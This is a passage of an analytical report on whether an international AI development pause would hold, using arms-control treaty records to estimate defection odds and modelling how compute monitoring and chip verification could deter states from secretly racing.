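On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, although his generals disliked it. Earthquake monitors can detect most underground tests, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and said it needed tests to modernise its weapons. It carried out more than 20 before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The United States stopped testing in 1992, a year after Gorbachev had announced a second moratorium, but by then the Cold War was over and Congress had forced the president to stop.

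First moves worked much better in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces and ships around the world and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar withdrawals and some further measures. According to a declassified American assessment on The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, these included reducing Soviet long-range warheads to 5,000, instead of the 6,000 that a new treaty allowed, and taking 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. The assessment adds that the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of those missiles, so part of Gorbachev's response would have happened in any case. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals. But a coup against Gorbachev had failed only weeks earlier, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and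 both leaders feared losing track of warheads scattered across its republics.

The most recent case is the American promise of April 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites. A Russian test the previous November had produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States gave up little, because it had already shown that it could shoot down a satellite and it kept the missiles. More than 30 countries made the same promise within two years, and 155 voted for a United Nations resolution supporting it. But only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite in this way, and the other three (Russia, China and India) did not join, so the followers' participation share in the formula was almost zero.

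In these cases, rivals did not follow larger sacrifices more readily than smaller ones, even though a larger sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity. The test moratorium was a large sacrifice and failed, and the satellite pledge was a small one and also failed with the countries that mattered. Visibility was not enough either, because anyone with the right instruments can detect a nuclear test or a shattered satellite, while the withdrawals of 1991 were hard to check. The 1991 case stands out because the rival already wanted to do what the first mover was doing.

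This makes q hard to estimate. Going first has no effect on a rival that wants the restriction enough to adopt it without an example, or on one that doesn't want it. It makes the most difference to a rival that would adopt the restriction if it trusted the other side but won't go first, as in a trust game. Since trust games arise at intermediate levels of danger, a government should expect q to be highest when its rival thinks AI is moderately dangerous, and low when the rival thinks it is safe.

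If we count only the principal rival's response, one of the four examples succeeded. Even if the cases were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 80%, and they are not random, since people remember dramatic gestures and forget most of the others. We can't estimate q from this record, but it gives reason to doubt any high estimate made without showing that the rival has its own motive to stop.

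Others must also follow soon enough to help whoever set the example. The United States halted testing in 1992, too late to help the Soviet planners of 1985. A laboratory that loses customers every month needs its rivals to follow within weeks or months, so its q should cover only that period.

### Whether AI companies copy each other

AI companies have adopted similar safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Some of this was probably imitation, but as with the British treaty, others were already pushing for the same thing. An outside evaluation group had been promoting such policies to the industry, and the British government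 had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

Amodei believes that setting an example has a strong effect, and that people underestimate it because it works without central direction. His evidence is that rivals become interested in practices that have drawn recruits away from them. The mechanism is plausible, but he is judging his own company's influence, and he would more easily notice the rivals who responded than those who did not. The mechanism also works best for practices that recruits like and that cost the employer little. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models might be less drawn to a company that had stopped building them.

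The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026 are a better test of whether others will follow, because the company adopted them alone and on a known date. Amodei named the evaluation organisation METR as an example of who might do the job, and compared the role to that of the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei cites the White House accord, which five other companies signed later in September, as a sign that the idea is spreading.

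The accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, but a company could meet that requirement without giving anyone an employee's access. Outside evaluation was also a familiar proposal long before September, and a company could sign the accord without letting evaluators in. The five other companies will have followed Anthropic's example when outsiders are working inside them, so q for this practice should depend on how many of them reach that point.

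Even if all of them do, q for a slowdown could be much lower, because a company that pauses could lose its place in the market, while one that accepts an evaluator gives up some privacy and staff time. It would be more relevant evidence if a rival copied Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research, or its postponement of a training run for security reasons.

Evaluators could still raise q for a pause indirectly, by making the pause believable. Smirnov's story of hidden laboratories was hard to refute because nobody could inspect every American company and university. An AI laboratory that announced a pause without inspectors would face the same suspicion.

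The first mover should also ask which rivals are likely to follow, since it may not need all of them. If one rival is certain to stop and the other two carry on, with leakage still at 60% and the cost still at 2, the two laboratories that stop remove 10% of the risk. The first mover's break-even probability is then 20%, the same as with a 10% chance that all three rivals follow. If two rivals are certain to stop, the break-even probability falls to 13%. A laboratory considering a pause might therefore gain more from one major rival's firm private assurance that it will stop too than from public praise by dozens of companies with no plans to build such a system.

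## Setting the odds of defection from the record of past treaties

The models of incentives show when a rival would be tempted to break a promise, but not how often governments give in. States have been making treaties to limit dangerous activities for more than a century, and the rate at which they broke them can serve as a first estimate of the defection probability, d. But the record can support almost any rate, depending on what one counts.

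### What to count

At the end of 2024, the Biological Weapons Convention had 186 members, and two of them, Russia and North Korea, were violating it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Russia inherited the secret Soviet programme, and the State Department believes Russia never shut it down. North Korea joined in 1987 and kept the programme it already had. The table shows what these findings imply for a five-year agreement between two states.

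| Method of counting | Result | Implied d |
|---|---|---|
| New violations per state per year | 2 in about 6,500, or 0.03% | 0.3% |
| States in violation | 2 of 186, or 1.1% | 2% |
| Share of all membership years spent in violation | 88 of about 6,500, or 1.4% | 3% |
| Violations by either superpower | 1 of 2, from the first day | 100% |
| Treaties with any violation | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The total of 6,500 membership years is based on an assumed average of 130 members over 50 years. The Soviet Union and Russia account for 50 of the 88 years in violation, and North Korea for the other 38.

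To estimate d, we need the chance that any party starts cheating before the agreement ends, so the natural unit is new violations per state per year. The rate should come from states with the means and a motive to cheat, because an average over all 186 members of the Biological Weapons Convention would include states like Fiji and Luxembourg, which had no use for such weapons. Few states qualify, so the estimate will be rough.

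The same difficulty affects judgements of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes a recurring verdict that the treaty has succeeded overall but failed in prominent cases where a state was determined to get the bomb. A country negotiating with a determined rival should give those failures more weight than the overall success.

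### From a yearly rate to an agreement

Let h be the chance that one party defects in a given year. The party keeps the agreement for a year with probability 1 − h, and for T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If there are n parties and each behaves independently, the chance that all of them keep it throughout is (1 − h)^(nT). So:

d = 1 − (1 − h)^(nT)

If each power has a 1% chance of defecting each year, the chance that at least one of two powers defects within five years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The table lists the break-even probabilities for the two powers, using the costs and effects from the running example.

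| Yearly rate (h) | d, two powers for five years | Break-even probability | d, ten parties for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 3.3% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% | 4.4% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 8.0% | 99.5% |

The ten-party column is too pessimistic if some of the parties hardly matter, because it counts cheating by any one of them as the end of the agreement.

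The formula assumes that h is the same every year. But a government that signs in bad faith cheats at once, as the Soviet Union did, while one that signs in good faith may be tempted later. Gan argues that the temptation would grow during an AI pause, because computing power would keep accumulating and a secret breakout would take less time. An average over the life of an old treaty could therefore be misleading for both the beginning and the end of an AI agreement.

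It is also doubtful that the two powers' risks of defection are independent. If any crisis that made one cheat would also make the other cheat, a rate of 1% a year for each power gives a d of 5% over five years instead of 10%.

Kaplow (2014) describes another kind of dependence. States are uncertain whether others are complying, so they learn from the treaty's record, becoming more willing to comply after years with few violations and more likely to cheat when cheating is widespread. In Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Japan's repeated consideration of nuclear weapons follows this logic, and statistical tests on the weapons programmes of NPT members support it. If one state's cheating leads three others to cheat, historians will record four violations. The first alone would have been enough to break an agreement between two powers, so counting all four would make h too high.

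### Ten agreements

| Agreement | Parties and years | Known or alleged violations | How they came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5; 1923–1936 | Italy and Japan built cruisers above the weight limit | British dockyard staff repaired an Italian cruiser at Gibraltar in 1936 | Little, as Japan had already given notice to leave |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Over 120; since 1963 | Soviet and American underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders | Air sampling | Diplomatic complaints; neither resumed tests in the atmosphere |
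| NPT | About 190; since 1970 | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran, Syria | Inspections and intelligence | Sanctions and military strikes; North Korea left and built the bomb |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 2; 1972–2002 | Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | American satellites, in 1983 | Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 186; since 1975 | Soviet Union and Russia, North Korea | Intelligence and defectors | Protests and sanctions |
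| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 2; 1988–2019 | Russian cruise missile with a banned range | American intelligence | The United States withdrew |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 198; since 1989 | Factories in China used the banned gas CFC-11 | Air monitoring stations | China enforced the ban; emissions fell |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 30; since 1992 | Russia stopped carrying it out in 2007 | Russia announced it | Russia left in 2023; the United States suspended its obligations |
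| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193; since 1997 | Syria and, by American accounts, Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Sudan | International investigations and intelligence | Sanctions |
| New START | 2; 2011–2026 | Russia refused inspections, then suspended its participation | Russia announced the suspension | The United States withheld data and inspections |

All ten treaties were violated at least once, but this doesn't show that states always cheat, because these are famous treaties and disputes are part of what made them famous. The violations also vary greatly in importance. The overweight cruisers made little difference to the naval balance, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme defeated the purpose of the treaty it violated.

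The Montreal Protocol has worked despite violations. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found insulating foam makers using the gas. By 2019 emissions had dropped again. *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. In the formula, this kind of cheating reduces f slightly and does not count as a collapse of the agreement.

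Similar violations can also end very differently. After American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, Washington told Moscow it would conclude no further agreements on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Gorbachev wanted such agreements and gave up the radar. Thirty years later, Russia denied that its missile broke the INF Treaty, and the treaty collapsed. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from the ABM, START and INF treaties that settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technical matters, above all on how committed the parties are to arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) examines Krasnoyarsk alongside Iraq, North Korea and German rearmament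 after Versailles. Krasnoyarsk is the only one of the four cases in which the violator reversed course without a war.

The closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China are the American treaties with Moscow. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, the INF Treaty 31, and START I and New START 15 each. Together they lasted 91 years, or 182 if we count each party's years separately. The parties committed three serious violations: the radar, the cruise missile and the suspension of New START. Three violations in 182 years is a rate of 1.6% a year for each party, which makes d about 15% for two powers over five years.

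With only three events, a standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from 0.3% to 4.8%, so d could be anywhere from 3% to 39%. Across that range, however, the break-even probability in the running example moves only from 2.1% to 4.3%.

### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have studied the NPT more than any other arms treaty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed 13 earlier studies of the treaty's effect (CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*). Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

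These studies face a selection problem because countries choose whether to join. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons will readily join, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then comparing members with otherwise very similar non-members. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

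For two states over five years, the members' rate gives a d of 11% and a break-even probability of 2.5%, while the non-members' rate gives a d of 50% and a break-even probability of 5.4%. If the treaty had no effect on the states most tempted to cheat, the non-members' rate would be the better guide.

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Governments that want a bomb hide their interest, so researchers can't perfectly match countries on how much they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Classifying a few secret programmes slightly differently can also change the findings, because so few countries have tried to build a bomb.

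The broadest study is much less encouraging. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review they published with colleagues in 2022. The team converted the results of 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties to a common scale. Trade and finance treaties had the effects that their drafters intended. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall. The only design feature that seemed to help them was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference.

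*Lessons for COP30* mistakes the number of treaties in existence, 250,000, for the number the review analyzed. The review excludes agreements between two countries, so it doesn't cover a pact between the United States and China. Larger negotiations tended to produce weaker results, which is some reason to expect better from a small one.

Above all, the review measures effects rather than compliance. A treaty that requires nothing new can have perfect compliance and no effect, so its d would be low and its f near zero. The finding on transparency is therefore only weak evidence that inspection fails to prevent cheating, but it does suggest that reporting rules alone won't get states to do what they would otherwise avoid.

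Researchers have also begun applying arms control data to AI. In April 2026, more than 20 teams looked for lessons in several arms control datasets maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026). One team scored treaties by how intensive their verification provisions are. The terms of a treaty are easier to record than violations, which governments conceal and dispute.

### Do states sign only what they would do anyway?

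In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or an army. So they recommended helping states that fell behind and discussing problems with them, rather than relying on punishment. Russia's failure to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time in the 1990s fits their account. The government said it lacked the money, and foreign donors then helped pay to close the factories.

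The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states might comply so often because they sign treaties that require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes states' behavior from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishments.

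A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of a treaty's members have no wish to cheat and the other 10% each have a 10% chance of cheating every year. The average rate is then 1% a year, so for two average members d is about 10% over five years. If both parties are from the tempted group, d is 65%.

An AI agreement that halves the risk would be deep, because it would stop companies from doing what they most want to do. It would be a mistake to combine its f of 0.5 with a d taken from a treaty that required no sacrifice from its members. For example, even excellent compliance with the White House accord would be poor evidence about compliance with a pause, because the accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

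Chayes and Chayes could still be right about many violations. A government might sign an AI treaty sincerely and then find that it can't control every company, or that the treaty's definition of a dangerous model has become obsolete. Better drafting and more inspectors would help with those problems, but they would do little to reassure a country whose rival wanted the technology badly enough to lie about it.

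### Hidden cheating and false accusations

Rates based on known violations are too low because some cheating goes undetected. Recent years appear to have especially few violations, because secret programmes take time to uncover. The United States first reported Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention to Congress in 1984, almost nine years after the treaty took effect. Russia began testing its banned cruise missile around 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse it of a violation until 2014. A five-year AI agreement could expire before anyone learned that a party had broken it.

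If other states discover only half of all serious violations, the true rate for the four treaties between Washington and Moscow is 3.3% a year rather than 1.6%, which raises the five-year value of d from 15% to 29%. Nobody knows what share they discover, and the treaties with the most inspection may look worse because inspectors find more violations.

False accusations have the opposite effect. Before the 2003 war, the United States accused Iraq of having weapons programmes that investigators later found it had mostly abandoned. In February 2026, American officials said that China had carried out secret nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban. The officials dated one test to 2020, but an international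 monitoring group said it had detected no such event, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). This may be a violation that took more than five years to become public, or there may have been no violation.

The State Department's findings are easy to count because they separate violations from compliance concerns, where it suspects a breach but the facts or the law are uncertain. For 2024 it reported compliance concerns about China and Iran under the Biological Weapons Convention. Adding them to Russia and North Korea raises the number of suspected violators from two to four. Under the NPT, it found that Iran and Syria had violated their duty to accept inspections, but it also assessed that Iran had not made a nuclear weapon. Iran would therefore be included in a count of broken rules but not in a count of new nuclear states.

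By 2022, American officials had found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). The United States (2025) added that Sudan had used chemical weapons. These five countries are 2.6% of the convention's members. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, still calls it one of the most successful disarmament treaties because members had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023. Syria, which had also declared stocks, used chemical weapons several times after joining.

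All these findings come from the US government, which judged that its own conduct in 2024 complied with every agreement. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that the report's 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges. Russia said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania violated the INF Treaty. Someone using Russia's findings would calculate a different violation rate for the same treaties.

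### Leaving legally

A party can also end its restraint lawfully, by giving notice and withdrawing from the treaty. This is not strictly a defection, but the restraint still ends, so withdrawals belong in the same calculation.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and the INF Treaty in 2019 after a Russian violation that is already in the count. Adding only the ABM withdrawal gives four breaks in 182 years, or 2.2% a year, and raises d from 15% to 20%. These withdrawals give an American president reason to consider that the United States, as well as China, could let an agreement fail.

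Withdrawal is usually less harmful than secret cheating, because the other parties know when to resume the restricted activity. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, the NPT requires three months and the Washington treaty required two years. An agreement that ends openly in its fourth year has still brought three years of restraint, so it is too pessimistic to treat it as no better than acting alone.

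Only North Korea has left the NPT, and no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. North Korea was already violating the treaty when it announced its departure in 2003, so it had used its years of membership to prepare. Its example also helps explain why no other country has left. A new government that regrets its predecessor's promise would have to expel the inspectors, and other countries would guess that it wanted nuclear weapons.

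Leaving an AI agreement might look much less suspicious than leaving the NPT. A government could say that it wanted better medicines or faster growth, and many of its citizens would agree. Withdrawal could therefore be more common.

A treaty can also expire, as New START did in February 2026. Expiry is not a defection, but the parties have to account for it when they choose T. At an annual defection rate of 3%, d is 6% for a one-year agreement and 26% for a five-year one. The shorter agreement has a lower d only because it covers less time, and much of the danger may come after it ends.

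### How an AI agreement would differ

The Washington Naval Treaty resembles an AI slowdown because a few powers limited the most advanced military technology of their day. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, whereas a laboratory could conceal an improvement in its algorithms, so d is higher for an AI slowdown. The naval powers also turned to cruisers, which the treaty limited less strictly. AI companies that accepted a limit on computing power could likewise put more effort into algorithms without breaking any rule.

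Nuclear missiles have no civilian use, so a state that gives some up loses no commercial income. AI is very valuable to both businesses and armies, which increases the reward for cheating and makes it easier to disguise forbidden work as permitted work. In this respect AI is more like biology. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and training the most advanced models needs large data centres, which are easier to find than fermenters. If an AI agreement included inspection, its d should be lower than the biological record suggests.

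The Montreal Protocol is the most hopeful comparison, since ozone loss, like a loss of control over AI, would have harmed everyone, including any country that cheated. But chemical companies had affordable substitutes for CFCs, and there is no substitute for a more capable AI system. The CFC-11 case also shows that companies may break an agreement without their government's approval.

A country that breaks the NPT needs years to build an arsenal, and other states may stop it before it finishes. Cheating on an AI treaty would be more tempting if a secret project could gain a lasting advantage within months.

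Politics probably raises d further. An earlier U.S. Department of State paper argued that Moscow has been willing to disregard its obligations when it sees the United States as an adversary, which is when arms control is most necessary. The record of treaties between Washington and Moscow also covers friendlier periods, such as the early 1990s, which may have lowered the average rate of violation. But Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, as would be the case in a pause between the two leading AI powers.

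These differences can't be added up precisely. If they roughly cancel out, the rate of 2.2% a year still applies, and d is 20% for the United States and China over five years. If hidden cheating doubles the rate, d is 36%. If the stronger temptations of AI double it again, d is 60%. A range of 20% to 60% therefore seems reasonable, which gives break-even probabilities of 2.9% to 7.0% in the running example.

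### If nobody can know the probability

Some opponents of a pause reject any such range. They argue that AI has no real precedent, and that permitted safety research may look exactly like a secret attempt to overtake everyone. No government could then tell from monitoring whether a rival was complying, so none could rationally rely on an agreement.

They are right that nobody can estimate d to within a few percentage points. But, as with the catastrophe probability, a government needs to know only if d is above or below the level at which the agreement stops being worthwhile. With the running example's figures, that level is:

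highest tolerable d = (50p − 1) / (1 + 45p)

This assumes that being cheated costs 2 units, the same as acting alone. A secret breakout could cost much more, so the table also gives the result for a cost of 10 units.

| Catastrophe probability | Highest tolerable d if being cheated costs 2 | Highest tolerable d if being cheated costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21% | 5% |
| 5% | 46% | 13% |
| 10% | 73% | 30% |
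| 20% | 90% | 50% |

If the probability of catastrophe is 10% and the loss from being cheated is 2, an agreement is worthwhile at any probability of defection, d, from 20% to 60%. If the loss is 10, the agreement is worthwhile only in the lowest quarter of that range, from 20% to 30%. Someone who expects a cheater to win permanent control of the world should therefore reject agreements that others would accept, even if they all agree about d.

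The opponents sometimes add that a government that can't estimate d should choose the option it could regret least. In the running example that option is joining, not racing as they claim. If the government joined, its greatest regret would be the 2 units it would lose if its rival cheated and no catastrophe was coming. If it refused, its regret could reach 49, because it would forgo a benefit of 50 to avoid a loss of 1 if the rival would have complied and catastrophe was otherwise certain. Racing minimises the greatest regret only if the loss from being cheated would exceed 49, or about half the loss from the catastrophe itself.

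## Allowing for detection and response

In the running example, a country that is cheated loses 2 units if the outcome is no worse than acting alone, and 10 if the rival breaks out in secret and gains a lasting advantage. Which figure applies depends largely on how long the cheating lasts before the other side responds. If China secretly continued development during a joint pause, the United States would lose most of its six-month lead in half a year and, with a catch-up time of 12 months, all of it in a year.

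The response window is the time in which discovering a violation still allows a useful response. Discovery takes up only part of it. An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. A government that takes three months to believe its inspectors and two more to restart its laboratories loses five months of the window.

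Let c be the chance that the party that keeps its word answers a violation in time. The expected cost of being cheated is then:

c × 2 + (1 − c) × 10

This replaces the single figure in the break-even formula. The table uses a defection probability, d, of 40% and assumes that a broken agreement removes 5% of the risk whether or not the response comes in time.

| Chance of answering in time (c) | Expected cost of being cheated | Break-even probability |
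|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 14% |
| 32% | 7.4 | 11% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 6.4% |
| 100% | 2 | 4.4% |

Detection also deters cheating, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to try it. If raising c to 80% also cut d from 40% to 10%, the threshold would fall to 2.8%.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

Gan's two-country model includes a game about this. Each country either pauses or secretly advances, and before paying for monitoring it receives:

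| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, they share control equally, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

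If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Successful cheating gains 0.7 over complying, and being caught takes 2.2 off the payoff from successful cheating. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. Cryptographers apply the same rule to an adversary who wants to stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

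To turn that chance into an amount of monitoring, suppose inspections would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%:

m = ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

Here ξ measures how tempting cheating is. With a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

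Each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains by cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of m, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Cooperation is therefore possible only if deterring cheating requires no more monitoring than that. The monitoring required is ξ / w, where ξ is 0.383 and w is the response window, so the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months.

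A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs its options as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The two countries would need six times as much monitoring to keep that chance of success below 10%. That is more than three times the most monitoring they would pay for. A country that fears a reckless rival should therefore want much more monitoring than deterrence requires.

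Deterrence also fails if the victim would not restart. In Gan's example, restarting is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat is credible. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the main scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than race. A follower that knows this can cheat without triggering a restart, however good the monitoring is. Greater danger makes a country less willing to start a race, but it can also make that country less willing to respond when another starts one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement is supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

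### The shrinking response window

Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that begins later catches up sooner, even though the follower starts just as far behind. Assuming each country will pay at most 1.5, the table shows how a later start shortens the time for detection and response and raises the cost of enough monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
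|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The window drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and cooperation cannot be sustained after that. At month 24, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, by which point the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. If the victim needs one month to restart its programme, the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9.

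Gan chose the payoffs and the price for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The dates also assume that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still finish first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The shrinking of the window depends less on these choices, because it follows from the growth in computing power.

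This growth is a problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, Tom Davidson has criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that developers could quickly redirect to making AI more capable if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, a cap on chips would stop the window from shrinking. Plan A mainly limits algorithms instead, on the grounds that better algorithms, unlike the chips in declared data centres, would spread to secret projects. The post accepts that limiting computing power might be easier to enforce.

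### Near-equal rivals and joint safety research

A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader has a catch-up time of 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement with such a rival could begin at Gan's baseline price for monitoring, but one could at half that price, because the catch-up time would then need to be only 3.4 months.

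China is probably between these cases, with a catch-up time of about eight months. Cooperation would then be supportable for only about the first four months, based on interpolation between Gan's results.

If two countries have equal capability and computing power, either would take the lead as soon as it cheated. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it is never supportable if six months is enough.

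Joint safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Suppose the agreement also obliges the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In the simulation, this cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, while the payoffs from cheating and racing stay the same. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more to prevent it. The smallest workable window falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before unless that cost rose by more than 27%.

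### What inspectors could check

Counting chips is the simplest check. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could compare the count with sales records.

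Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to licensed data centres that each side could audit. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, a reader of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes Plan A's estimate of the untraced chips as between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI computing power. China has about 11% of the world total, so the upper figure would be about an eighth of China's chips. On Gan's assumptions, a secret project with 1.4% of the world's chips and no way to get more would still need over 13 years to make the progress that the United States could make in 18 months at full speed. It would need less time if it began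 with better models or copied from others.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty in more detail, including limits on the number of calculations used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover training runs no larger than those behind models already in use. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Policing research is much harder than counting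 chips, because researchers can develop ideas without using a data centre.

Checking what a data centre computes without relying on people inside it will take longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. In one scheme, countries would install special-purpose hardware in their data centres to record the computations. A separate data centre, verified by both sides, would then check the records without revealing their contents.

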